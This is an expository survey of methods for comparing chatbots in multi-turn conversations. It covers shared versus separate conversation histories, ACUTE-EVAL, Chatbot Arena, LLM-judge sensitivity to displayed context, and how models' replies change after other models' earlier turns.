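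The user's next message also depends on what the system just wrote. For this reason, *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) evaluates routers, programs that choose which language model answers each message, in two ways. One test replays 3,996 recorded conversations, so the user's next message stays the same whichever model the router picks. In the other, a simulated user reads the chosen model's answer, then asks another question or ends the conversation, and a judge rates each answer in the context of its own conversation. Only the second test can show that a vague answer led the user to ask an extra question.

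### Comparing two finished conversations

The simplest way to keep the histories apart is to let different people talk to each system and compare the transcripts afterwards. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) turned this into a standard method. A rater sees two complete conversations side by side, one from each model. The human partners' messages are grey and the models' are coloured, and the rater judges only the models. One question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

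Li and colleagues wanted to catch faults that only show over several turns, such as repetition, without relying on numerical scores.

The wording of the question affected how much raters agreed. Li and colleagues tried 13 versions, with about 20 raters for each. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of raters agreed. When they asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to name the interesting one, 86.7% agreed.

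The results only partly support the paper's claim that the method is more sensitive than numerical scores. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, the method found significant differences in eight of ten pairings, while scores found them in six. In small talk, when the question was which speaker was more engaging, the method found differences in three of nine pairings and scores found them in five. The method found differences in all nine only when each model had written both sides of its conversation, a setup called self-chat.

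Self-chat takes less human effort because each model talks to itself, but it can change the result. A chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face beat a simpler baseline in 55% of comparisons when people wrote the other side of the conversation, but in only 26% when it talked to itself. Its self-chats quickly degenerated, and human partners had apparently kept its other conversations from doing so. So even when each system keeps its own history, its win rate depends partly on who it talks to. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise care in drawing conclusions from it.

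### Sending one message to two conversations

In the live version of this design, one person talks to both systems at once. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

Petrova and colleagues used a similar setup in their HUMAINE study but recruited the participants themselves. 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to both models for at least three turns (the median was six), and then compared the models on five questions. One was about how smoothly each model managed the conversation, which would be hard to judge from a single reply.

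The two models in each comparison almost certainly had different contexts from the second message onwards, although the paper describes them as "identical conversational contexts". The paper doesn't specify what each model received besides the participant's messages, but an earlier post by the team, *HUMAINE* (2025), reports 41,934 "distinct conversations (2 per participant)" and 21,352 completed sets of votes. That is about two transcripts for each comparison, as one would expect if each model kept its own replies, whereas a single shared conversation would give about one.

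The researchers had a good reason for not letting people hold two independent conversations. If one model gives a short answer and the other writes a long tutorial, the participant will ask them different things next, and the vote will partly reflect the difference in questions. Sending the same message to both models prevents this, but a question about the tutorial won't make sense in the conversation with the model that didn't write it.

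Some messages can be misleading as well as puzzling. Suppose one system asks whether the user has any allergies, the other suggests lentils, and the user replies "only shellfish" to both. In the first conversation, the reply indicates what to avoid, but the second system may reasonably interpret it as a request for shellfish. FFAEval's shared history prevents this cascading bias.

In short chats, sending both models the same follow-up may not often make one of the conversations go wrong. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read the transcripts, and it judged that 92.6% of the conversations achieved their purpose. That figure should be much lower if one conversation in each pair had regularly gone wrong. Most of the conversations (71.5%) were requests for information, where a follow-up question often suits both models.

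The figure may also be high because many participants, seeing two different answers, asked only questions that worked for both. This keeps the comparison simple, but it leaves out the specific follow-ups that would test whether a model can build on what it wrote earlier, so each system's own history is hardly used.

When a message does go wrong, a live participant should be better able than a rater under random display to understand why the second system's reply seems out of place, because the participant wrote the message and can see both conversations. Even so, participants may not make allowances for this when they vote.

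### Votes on replies and votes on conversations

Smith and colleagues tested the same chatbots both with a shared conversation history and with each chatbot's own history. Their strongest model was a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters that had to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply. They compared it with the same model without the minimum length, a model of the same size not trained on dialogue, and a version of BlenderBot with 90 million parameters.

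When the models shared a history, workers voted on each pair of replies during a live chat. When each model kept its own, other workers compared two finished conversations, as in ACUTE-EVAL. The table shows how often workers preferred the strongest model when asked which they would rather have a long conversation with.

| Difference between the models | Shared history: replies won | Shared history: conversations won | Own histories: chats with people | Own histories: self-chats |
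|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 67% | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Size of model | 52% | 49% | 56% | 55% |
| Training on dialogue | 82% | 93% | 70% | 66% |

The shared-history figures leave out the first turn. "Conversations won" counts a conversation for the strongest model if it won more of the remaining five turns than its rival. Combining votes this way makes a steady lead look larger. If the turns were independent, a model that wins 82% of replies would win about 96% of conversations, so the rise from 82% to 93% is expected. The 93% is also based on five votes per conversation, while the 70% next to it is based on one.

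Even so, the shared history clearly did better at detecting the lack of dialogue training, perhaps because replies that don't fit stand out more during a chat. Workers who chose the trained model's replies often explained their choice with words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges".

Finished conversations had a small advantage for reply length. Smith and colleagues think the difference is easier to see when two whole transcripts are side by side. This advantage may mean less than it seems to, because a reader can see at a glance that one transcript is longer and may prefer it without having found anything better in it. For which model was more interesting, the two methods were nearly equal, at 85% for finished conversations and 84% for the shared history.

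The difference in size was the hardest to detect. The larger model won 56% of comparisons between finished conversations and about half of those with a shared history. A third method, in which workers talked to one model for six turns and then scored it out of five, was slightly more sensitive than either. The researchers calculated from these scores that the larger model would win 60% of the time. Each model also continues its own conversation in this method, so own-history designs were the most sensitive for two of the three pairs, though only by small margins.

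The size comparison also shows how voting on single replies can exaggerate a small quirk. On the first turn, workers preferred the larger model only 26% of the time, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the smaller one. The larger model won 48% of all replies, but 52% when the first turn was excluded. Both results are close to a tie, but that one turn changed which model came out ahead. A rater who reads the whole conversation can treat the missing greeting as one small fault among six replies.

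The two methods differ in more than the history, so the gaps in the table don't measure the effect of history alone. In one, the raters chat and vote on each reply, and in the other they read somebody else's conversation and vote once. Smith and colleagues also had no independent measure of which model was better. They expected the strongest model to win and treated a higher win rate as a sign of greater sensitivity. They note that three pairs of models are too few for a general rule. Their results do suggest that researchers should use votes during the chat to find replies that don't fit the conversation, and votes on whole conversations to find differences that build up gradually.

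### What it costs to compare whole conversations

Two transcripts take longer to read than one, but in Smith and colleagues' study, voting on finished conversations still took less time than voting during a live chat. Going by the paper's average hours and vote counts, each vote took about 67 seconds of work for finished conversations and 89 seconds for live chats. Workers in the live chat had to write a message before each choice, which apparently takes longer than reading two short chats.

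Someone has to hold the conversations first, but researchers can then reuse them. Twenty conversations from each of two models make 400 possible pairs. Li and colleagues took many of their conversations from earlier papers, and researchers can compare a new model with an old one without holding new conversations with the old one. The risk is that the result depends on a few conversations that may not be typical. Li and colleagues showed each pair at most once, and found that a greater variety of pairs made their results easier to replicate.

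These savings probably don't carry over to long conversations with current models. The chatbots in both studies made small talk in a sentence or two. A current model may write a page at a time, and a rater would need much more than 67 seconds to read two six-turn conversations that long. Live participants read as they go, but they still have to read both conversations. In HUMAINE, the typical participant took about 15 minutes to talk to two models and compare them.

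Another objection is that the two conversations may be about different things. If one person talks to A about hiking and another talks to B about tax returns, a rater may prefer A because hiking is more fun. Li and colleagues checked for bias by putting the same model on both sides, and the votes split close to 50–50. This suggests there is little bias, but differences in topic could still add a lot of noise.

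A rough calculation shows that this noise does less harm than the mismatch in random display. Suppose A would win 60% of the time if both conversations were about the same topic. If differences in topic randomly raise or lower A's log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, its average win rate falls to about 58%. With a standard deviation of 2, it falls to 56%, and the study needs nearly three times as many votes to detect A's lead. A still comes out ahead because the topics help and hurt it equally often, whereas under random display the better system can lose no matter how many votes the researchers collect.

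The calculation assumes that neither system gets better topics by chance or by design, so researchers should assign people to systems at random. If a system steers its user towards a more interesting topic, supporters of separate histories would want to credit the system rather than treat the difference as noise.

The hardest objection to answer is that one vote covers the whole conversation. If a model loses after six turns, nobody knows which reply caused the loss, and the six may not have counted equally. Smith and colleagues asked workers to rate each reply as well as the whole conversation, and found that ratings of later replies tended to predict the final score better. They suspect that people remember the most recent turns more strongly.

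Getting only one vote per conversation may not matter much for choosing a chatbot, since users also judge a conversation as a whole, but it's a real drawback for training one. A reward model that learns to score single replies gets one vote instead of the six that the shared-history method would have supplied, and that vote doesn't show which reply to reward. Researchers can ask for ratings along the way, as Smith and colleagues did, but this interrupts the conversation. Smith and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of pairwise vote, with one vote on a reply for every five on self-chats. That gave the model trained on dialogue 69%, compared with 66% for self-chats alone, so mixing recovered little of what the live chats had shown.

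### How Arena handles longer conversations

Arena is the largest live platform where each model keeps its own conversation history, and its published data include a separate conversation for each side. But the models keep their own histories only until the visitor votes, because the models that take over after the vote may be shown replies they didn't write.

In LMArena's figures for the summer of 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and 17.76% of those first votes followed a conversation of more than one turn. So only about one vote in eight was a first vote comparing two multi-turn conversations, each written from the start by one of the competing models. About three in ten votes came later in a session. All of these votes counted towards the same leaderboard.

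In 2025, the new models always inherited earlier replies. Whether they still do in 2026 is less clear, because Arena now warns visitors that the previous conversation may not carry over when the models change. A vote on a later message could therefore follow an inherited history or something close to a fresh start.

LMArena's analysis somewhat supports letting each model keep its own history. Google's Gemini models won less often after the first vote in a session. When the previous winning reply also came from a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less between the first vote and the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. One would expect this if replies like a model's own are easier for it to continue. But OpenAI's models gave mixed results in the same test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better after the first vote than on it.

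Visitors' taste could also explain the Gemini result. A visitor who has just voted for a Gemini reply may like the way Gemini models write, and would then be more likely to vote for the next Gemini reply whatever history the model received. To separate the two explanations, Arena would have to assign the earlier reply at random instead of letting the visitor's vote decide.

The question came up again in 2026, when Arena began turning 10% of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models did better when they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its Bradley–Terry model to remove this advantage from the scores, and since May it has counted the votes from these comparisons.

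Arena calls the advantage a bias, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare two models on a conversation that came from one company. Someone who thinks each system should keep its own history might want to leave in any part of the advantage that comes from a model continuing its own company's replies better, since people who stay with that company's chatbot would benefit from it. But Arena is right to remove any part that only reflects the tastes of people who were already chatting with that company's model.

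## Do judgements change with the history that is shown?

When a model does better after earlier replies from its own company, researchers can't tell from Arena's votes how much of the advantage comes from better new replies and how much from voters' tastes, because a different history usually also leads to different new replies. To measure how the history affects voters, researchers have to keep the replies being compared fixed and change only the displayed context.

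Huang and colleagues varied the history shown to an LLM judge, and other researchers varied the history shown to people. These experiments hid part of the history or added background to it, but none replaced one system's history with another's.

### Hiding the assistant's turns from an LLM judge

Huang and colleagues tested whether chatbots need to see their own earlier replies. They took 300 real conversations of five to ten rounds, selected by keywords related to coding or mathematics, and had four models answer the user's message at each round. Each model answered twice, once with the full history and once with only the user's messages and a short placeholder in place of the assistant's earlier replies. From the second round on, GPT-5 compared the two replies and chose the better one or declared a tie, giving roughly 1,200 to 2,700 comparisons per model. Both replies in a pair came from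 the same model, so any preference GPT-5 had for one company's style couldn't affect the result.

When the judge saw the logged conversation, including the original chatbots' replies, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B did better when they had the full history. Huang and colleagues then gave the judge all the replies again, but showed only the user's messages above them. For all four models, the replies written without the assistant's turns now did at least as well as those written with the full history. The models apparently wrote nothing new for this test, so the change in display must have changed the judge's preferences.

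It is harder to say which display led to fairer judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing the assistant's turns may bias the judge towards replies from a model that also saw them. A reply that keeps the headings and tone of the last three could look like a natural continuation. But hiding the turns can also keep the judge from noticing mistakes. Suppose the assistant has given a list and the user writes, "The second one is not working." A model that never saw the list has to guess what the second item was, and a judge that hasn't seen it either can't tell whether the guess is right. Huang and colleagues had this problem in mind when they based their main results on the judge that saw both sides of the conversation.

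Hidden mistakes probably don't explain the whole shift. If the judge had only lost the ability to spot wrong guesses, its votes should have moved towards an even split, but some results went past that and favoured the replies written without the assistant's turns. Those replies had to be self-contained, which may have helped them, since a reply that begins "in the second function, change the return value" is hard to follow when the judge can't see the function. The full history may also have made some replies worse, because models sometimes copy faults from earlier turns, and the judge may have overlooked those faults when the history it saw contained the same ones.

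Under both displays, replies gained when the model that wrote them had seen roughly the same history as the judge. A context mismatch would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that catches more mistakes when it sees more. The experiment can't separate these explanations without an independent measure of which reply was better. The shift also varied in strength. In an earlier run with a different prompt, Qwen3-4B still did slightly better when given the full history on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, even though the judge again saw only the user's messages.

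Another run changed the history itself as well as the display. It replaced the logged replies with each model's own earlier replies, and the judge read each new reply after its own history. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred the replies written without assistant turns. Huang and colleagues write in one appendix that full-history replies had won for these two models in the logged conversations, which would make this a complete reversal. But in another appendix they describe some of the same logged-history results as rough ties.

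| What the judge saw | Who wrote the earlier assistant turns | Which replies did better | What changed from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logged conversation | The original chatbots | Those with full history, for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B; close for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B | |
| The user's messages only | The original chatbots | Neither, or those without assistant turns, for all four models | The display |
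| Each reply's own history | The model being tested | Those without assistant turns, for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B | The display, the models' input and the replies |

The last row is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the display. The two models may have written worse replies after their own earlier replies than after another chatbot's, and the judge may have responded to that difference. Another run, in which the judge reads the last row's replies under the logged conversation, would separate the effect of the display from the change in the replies. It would also be the closest of these comparisons to random display, where a reply appears under a history that the model that wrote it never saw. In the second row, by contrast, the judge sees less of the history than some of the models did, but nothing that they didn't see.

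Close results also changed with other parts of the display. GPT-5 normally read the reasoning that the three smaller models produced before answering. When it read only their final answers, two results that had been rough ties shifted. GPT-OSS-20B's result now slightly favoured the replies without assistant turns, and DeepSeek-R1's slightly favoured full history. The other two models' results did not change direction.

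All of this assumes that GPT-5 judges replies much as a person would. One author scored a sample of its decisions by hand and agreed with it about quality in 54 of 60 cases in an earlier version of the paper and 74 of 80 in the current one. That agreement is good, but it comes from a single person who knew what the study was about, and it doesn't show whether ordinary raters would also judge differently when the assistant's turns are removed.

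### People can't mark down what they can't see

Crowdworkers become more lenient when they see less of a conversation. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took replies from 40 conversations in which one person asked for a film and another recommended one. Workers judged the same replies after reading none, some or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers answered each question about each reply, and 78 took part in the study.

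Workers said more often that the recommended film suited the user's request when they saw none of the earlier conversation than when they saw some or all of it. Without the history, they also rated more replies as useful. Siro and colleagues think workers gave the recommender the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. If a user asks for "another one like that", almost any film could seem like a good answer to a worker who doesn't know what "that" was.

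The workers also agreed less about whether a film suited the request when they saw less of the earlier conversation. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.53 with no earlier conversation, 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. On whether the film was useful, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68 and then fell to 0.56 when workers saw the whole conversation. For this question, they also saw what the user said next, and a user can turn down a film even if it fits the request perfectly.

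These workers rated one reply at a time, so the study has no win rates, but a rough calculation shows how this leniency could affect a comparison. Suppose A recommends a suitable film 90% of the time and B 70% of the time. A rater who knows the request always prefers a suitable film to an unsuitable one, and otherwise chooses A or B equally often. Only A's film is suitable in 27% of comparisons and only B's in 7%, and the remaining 66% split evenly, so A wins 60%. A rater who can't tell which films are suitable chooses each system 50% of the time, so hiding the history removes A's lead in this example.

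This is the main risk of showing raters only the user's turns, though it may be small when those turns contain most of what a rater needs. Siro and colleagues found that workers who saw the first message in which the user asked for a film or described a preference gave ratings similar to those of workers who saw everything, and had much less to read. Users in these conversations tended to say what they wanted early and stick to it. In a debugging conversation, where each request depends on the last piece of code, the first message would presumably help much less.

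A summary also gives raters less to read, but its wording may affect their verdict. Workers judged the film suitable in 60% of conversations when GPT-4 summarised the earlier conversation, and in 52.5% when it wrote only a statement of what the user was looking for. The difference is three conversations out of 40, so it could easily be chance. Still, a researcher who shows a summary is giving raters a context that no system received, and the summary may leave out the detail that makes one reply better than the other.

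### Added background moved LLM judges more than people

*Contextualized Evaluations* added context, rather than removing it as Siro and colleagues did, and reports separate results for people and LLM judges. The researchers took 1,881 vague questions and invented an average of about nine follow-up questions, with answers, for each. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure. Two models answered the original question without seeing the follow-ups. Evaluators then compared the two answers, seeing either the original question alone or the question with its follow-ups and their answers.

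Five LLM judges compared each pair of models on all 1,881 questions. Human raters compared each pair on 100 questions, with three raters for each comparison. The table gives the share of majority verdicts that went to the first model, excluding ties.

| Models compared | People, question only | People, with background | LLM judges, question only | LLM judges, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
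| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 45% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 61% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 42% | 42% | 58% | 47% |

The background changed the LLM judges' favourite in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level before. People kept the same favourite every time. The LLM judges' verdicts moved by about 0.46 in log-odds in the first pair, 0.20 in the second and 0.47 in the third. A shift of 0.46 against the better system would turn a true win rate of 60% into 49%, so it could easily decide a contest between similar models.

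There are too few human verdicts to conclude that people ignore which history is shown. After ties and comparisons without a majority are excluded, each cell of the table has only 70 to 85 verdicts. Treating the two conditions as separate samples gives each change a margin of error of around 15 percentage points, so people could have shifted as far as the LLM judges did without the study detecting it. The five-point fall for Claude could also be noise.

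The human raters' task changed along with the display. Raters who saw the background had to check whether each answer satisfied every follow-up question before giving an overall preference. The LLM judges gave a preference without this step. An effect on people could therefore have come from either the checklist or the background, and the checklist may also have made people less willing to pick a winner when both answers passed. Among human raters, ties rose from 4% to 18% for Claude and Llama and from 7% to 13% for Gemma and Jamba, but fell slightly for GPT-4o and Gemini. Among the LLM judges, ties fell from between 6% and 8% to less than 1%.

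Background also made the LLM judges agree more with one another. In the first pair, for example, the average share of judges who sided with the majority rose from 68% to 78%. But the LLM judges didn't agree more with people. The two groups had the same favourite in two pairs when they saw only the question, and in one when they saw the background. They judged different numbers of questions, so the comparison is only rough. Higher agreement among judges doesn't prove that a display has made their verdicts more accurate, since a misleading history could lead every judge to make the same mistake.

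People's preferences changed when the models also received the history and wrote new answers. GPT-4o's share of the raters' verdicts rose to 62% and Gemma's to 59%, which put both ahead of models they had trailed. In this study, showing the history to the models affected human preferences more clearly than showing it to the raters. This gives some support to researchers who worry that a shared history changes the models' replies.

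### The same words, read aloud

The way a rater receives a reply can affect the judgement even when the words are the same. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from real chats, each with a pair of replies. All raters read the conversation history. One group then read the replies, while the other heard speech software read them aloud. Both groups scored each reply from 1 to 100. The study kept 94 raters, which gave about nine scores for each reply in each format.

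The listeners and the readers preferred the same reply in only 53 of the 100 exchanges, close to the 50 expected by chance. Part of this disagreement is noise. Many pairs of replies had nearly equal scores, so small differences between the two groups could change which reply had the higher average, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only the exchanges with a clearer winner. But noise doesn't explain all of it, because a statistical model that let the effect of speech vary between exchanges fitted the scores significantly better than one that didn't. Speech seems to have helped the first reply in some exchanges and the second in others, with no overall shift in either direction.

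A more useful result for most text-based studies is that outsiders who read the conversations as text gave the replies average scores within half a point of those from the people who had held the conversations. Reading a transcript instead of taking part in the chat evidently didn't make raters harsher or kinder overall. It may still have changed which reply they preferred, because two groups can give the same average score while preferring different replies.

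Broukhim and colleagues also turned the history itself into speech for 30 of the exchanges. Two groups of raters, one of 22 and one of 23, heard it either in a single voice or with a separate voice for each speaker. The words of the history were the same in every version, so this tests whether judgements change with how raters take in a conversation, not with whose conversation it is.

### A history that belongs to another reply

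Missing context makes evaluators overlook faults, and context from the wrong source can make them find faults that aren't there. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) demonstrated both with LLM judges. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

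Kumar and colleagues then showed a plausible document of the same length as the real one, but which the answer hadn't come from. False complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. Choosing at random which system's history to display creates a similar problem for the other system, whose answer appears under a conversation it didn't come from. For example, B's cooking time for salmon might appear under a conversation about lentils.

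A correct document can also mislead a judge. For news summaries, giving the judge the source article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct summary by someone else removed 82% of that gain. The judge likely treated differences between the two summaries as mistakes, even though an article can have many good summaries. Raters might use an earlier reply in a displayed history as a standard in the same way. If A has recommended lentils and explained why, a rater may mark B down for a different approach to dinner that would have looked fine in B's own conversation.

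A better judge did not solve these problems, because it could not recover information it wasn't shown. Kumar and colleagues used three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a test of whether statements were faithful to their sources, where guessing scores 0.5, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

However, the judges found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with all of it. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the source lowered the share of errors they found by 2 to 5 percentage points. If people judge similarly, a study could shorten a long history considerably without doing much harm, as long as it keeps the turns that both replies depend on. Choosing those turns is harder when the two systems have different histories, because the turn that explains A's reply may not exist in B's conversation.

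LLM judges made these judgements about single answers, and the material that changed was a document, not a conversation. Zhu and colleagues swapped vivid and flat histories between two sets of replies, which is closer to the question of whose history raters see, but they also used an LLM judge.

The evidence on whether the source of the history affects human raters' judgements is indirect. Siro and colleagues found that people judge a reply more strictly when they can compare it with the conversation before it. If they see the wrong conversation, the same comparison should lead them to penalise a good reply, at least when the mismatch is obvious, as with lentils and salmon.

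People's steady preferences in *Contextualized Evaluations* offer little reassurance on this point. Neither model had seen the invented background, so both answers could fit it only by luck, and it could affect both in the same way. Under random display, one model has seen the history that raters are shown, so only the other model's reply has to fit it by luck.

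## Does a system answer differently after another system's words?

A shared history prevents the context mismatch, but at least one system then has to continue a conversation containing replies it didn't write. If those replies change its answer, the rater sees an answer that fits the conversation but differs from what the system would have given its own user.

### How earlier replies affect the next one

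Before each turn, the software sends the model a transcript that labels every message as the user's or the assistant's, and the model writes the assistant's next message. The assistant label is normally the same whoever wrote the text. If a researcher puts A's lentil recipe into B's transcript, B continues much as it would from its own suggestion, and may pick up A's style, assumptions and mistakes. When Huang and colleagues filled the assistant's turns with random text, GPT-5.2 apologised in one reply and wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

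*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) gave models the first five turns of existing dialogues and had them write the sixth. The models adapted their wording to the dialogue, and how they adapted it depended on which of the two speakers they were replacing.

Mistakes can carry over too. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 GPT-5.2 replies from 150 real conversations for what they call context pollution. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) in 59 conversations. Most often, the reply stuck to the content or approach of an earlier answer when the user had asked for something else. Other replies reused faulty code or repeated a false fact. In one example, a user had code built on a technique called UMAP and asked to use t-SNE instead. The new code kept a setting from the old code, which caused a bug.

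To test whether the earlier replies caused the pollution, or just the length of the conversation, the researchers retested the three most common kinds, which made up 96 of the flagged replies. They replaced every earlier assistant turn with filler of equal length, taken from Wikipedia or unrelated computer code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no pollution in any of the new replies. This is not very surprising, because a reply can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in the history. Some of the flagged replies would probably also have passed on a second attempt with the original history, so rerunning them that way would have been a useful control. Still, the test makes it unlikely that length alone was the cause.

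The histories came from logged conversations with GPT-4 models, so they were off-policy, and GPT-5.2 was repeating another model's mistakes. The same could happen to B in a comparison that uses A's history. But GPT-5.2 might also repeat its own mistakes, so the 14.3% doesn't measure the extra harm from an off-policy history.

Language models can repeat a type of behaviour from turn to turn without copying anything specific. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked models series of similar questions and recorded whether each answer was, for example, a refusal or a factual error. On one set of unsafe requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. On trivia questions, they were wrong 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. The difference on trivia was only 2 percentage points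 for GPT-5 and 4 for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures probably overstate the influence of the history, because neighbouring questions were similar and a run of refusals may just reflect a run of bad requests. In a further test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Simhi and colleagues compared answers to the same question after different preceding answers. The answers then differed by 3 to 20 points, depending on the behaviour and the set of questions. The effect of earlier answers largely disappeared when successive questions were unrelated. The models were always continuing their own replies, but a refusal written by A would presumably also make B more likely to refuse.

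### A ranking that changed with the history

In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a chatbot tested on human-written conversations is never given its own earlier replies as context. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for models that answer questions about a passage of text. In the usual test, a model answers recorded questions from a conversation between two people. After each question, the software adds the human's answer to the history and discards the model's.

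The researchers compared this test with live conversations. People who couldn't see the passage asked one of four models 8 to 12 questions, then read the passage and marked the answers. Two other people checked the marks. The 1,446 conversations contained 15,059 questions and answers. The researchers also repeated the usual test with each model's own answers in the history.

| Model | Recorded questions, human-written history (F1) | Recorded questions, own history (F1) | Live conversations (correct answers) |
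|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the human's, so its scores can't be compared with the percentages, but the rankings can. With human-written histories, GraphFlow beat BERT and ExCorD was clearly ahead of HAM. In live conversations, BERT beat GraphFlow and ExCorD was level with HAM.

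The reversal between BERT and GraphFlow is weaker evidence than it appears, because the live difference of 1.6 points could be due to chance and the two models were asked different questions. The passage had no answer to 34.6% of BERT's questions, compared with 20.6% of GraphFlow's. On the answerable questions, GraphFlow scored 83.2% and BERT scored 75.9%.

The own-history scores are better evidence, because the recorded questions were the same for every model. When each model's own answers replaced the human ones, GraphFlow lost 15.3 points and the other three models lost between 6.5 and 8.6, which put GraphFlow five points behind BERT. GraphFlow had particular trouble with questions the passage didn't answer. It recognised 59% of them after human answers, but only 33% after its own.

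Some of the lost points came from the recorded questions, which had been asked in response to the human answers. Li, Gao and colleagues examined 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best model, and found that 23% of the questions were no longer valid after the model's own answers. In one example, the first question was about the band Frenzal Rhomb's first song. The human had answered "Punch in the Face", but the model replied that it couldn't answer, so the "it" in the next question, "How did it fare?", had nothing to refer to.

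In 44% of the broken questions, as in this one, a word such as "it" had lost its meaning. Another 39% didn't fit the conversation, for instance because they mentioned something that had never come up. In the remaining 17%, the correct answer had changed. The own-history design can break questions in the same ways when it sends one person's message to two different conversations.

The researchers proposed rewriting the broken questions. A program works out what "it" refers to in the human conversation and in the model's. If the two differ, the program replaces "it" with the name from the human conversation. The program caught 72% of the broken questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were broken. Rewriting changed the scores by at most 1.4 points and did not change the ranking. For most pairs of models, it made the test agree more often with people about which model did better on a given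 passage, but still on fewer than 70% of passages.

Rewriting the dinner question would turn "How long does it take to cook?" into "How long do the lentils take to cook?" B could answer that, and a rater could compare the answer with A's. But B had suggested salmon, so the question would seem unconnected to what B had said.

These four models are much simpler than current chatbots, since they can only copy a phrase from the passage or decline to answer. The supplied histories also came from people, whose answers were usually correct. A history written by a rival system may contain more mistakes, but it may also be closer to what the system being tested would have written.

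### Switching models before the last reply

Arena found that models did better after replies from their own company's models, but its votes can't show whether their replies were better or just more to voters' taste. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks that software can score. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last one. The researchers compared the second model's score with the one it got when it wrote every reply itself. They tested all 72 possible switches among nine models, with 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

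In the first benchmark, CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage that stays in its input throughout, and only the last answer counts. In the second, Multi-IF, the user adds instructions, such as a length limit or a required word, in each of three turns, and the conversation succeeds only if the model follows all of them.

Most switches made no detectable difference. Of the 72 switches, 16 changed the score significantly on CoQA and 18 did on Multi-IF, compared with about four expected by chance on each. The largest changes on CoQA were about 4 points in either direction. On Multi-IF, the largest loss was 8 points and the largest gain was 13.

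On average, models scored slightly higher when they continued another model's conversation. Across all 72 switches, the mean gain works out at 0.4 points on CoQA and 2.0 on Multi-IF, and 25 of the 34 significant changes were gains. On Multi-IF, the small model GPT-5-nano gained between 6 and 13 points whichever model came before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse after every other model, although none of these losses was significant by itself. Some of the gains on Multi-IF may not come from the last reply, because the score also reflects how well the first model followed the earlier instructions.

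CoQA is therefore the cleaner test, and it shows how a shared history can affect a comparison. The table gives the F1 scores of two models that reacted in opposite ways.

| Who wrote the earlier answers | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-2.5-72B | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model wrote its own | 77.4 | 72.4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75.5 | 72.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.0 | 72.6 | 0.4 |
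| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9 | 75.6 | −0.7 |

DeepSeek's lead shrinks in every row where the two models share a history, and it disappears when Claude wrote the answers in that history. The lead averages 0.9 points across histories from the seven other models. This pair shows one of the larger changes, and scores from 200 conversations are noisy, so other comparisons would usually change less.

A formula that Khraishi and colleagues fitted to their results helps explain why a neutral source doesn't solve the problem. It divides the change in B's score after A's replies into four parts:

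Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Here μ is the average change over all switches. The term α_A is the extra help or harm that A's replies bring to whichever model continues them, β_B is how B tends to respond to other models' replies, and ε is the remainder. The formula accounts for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

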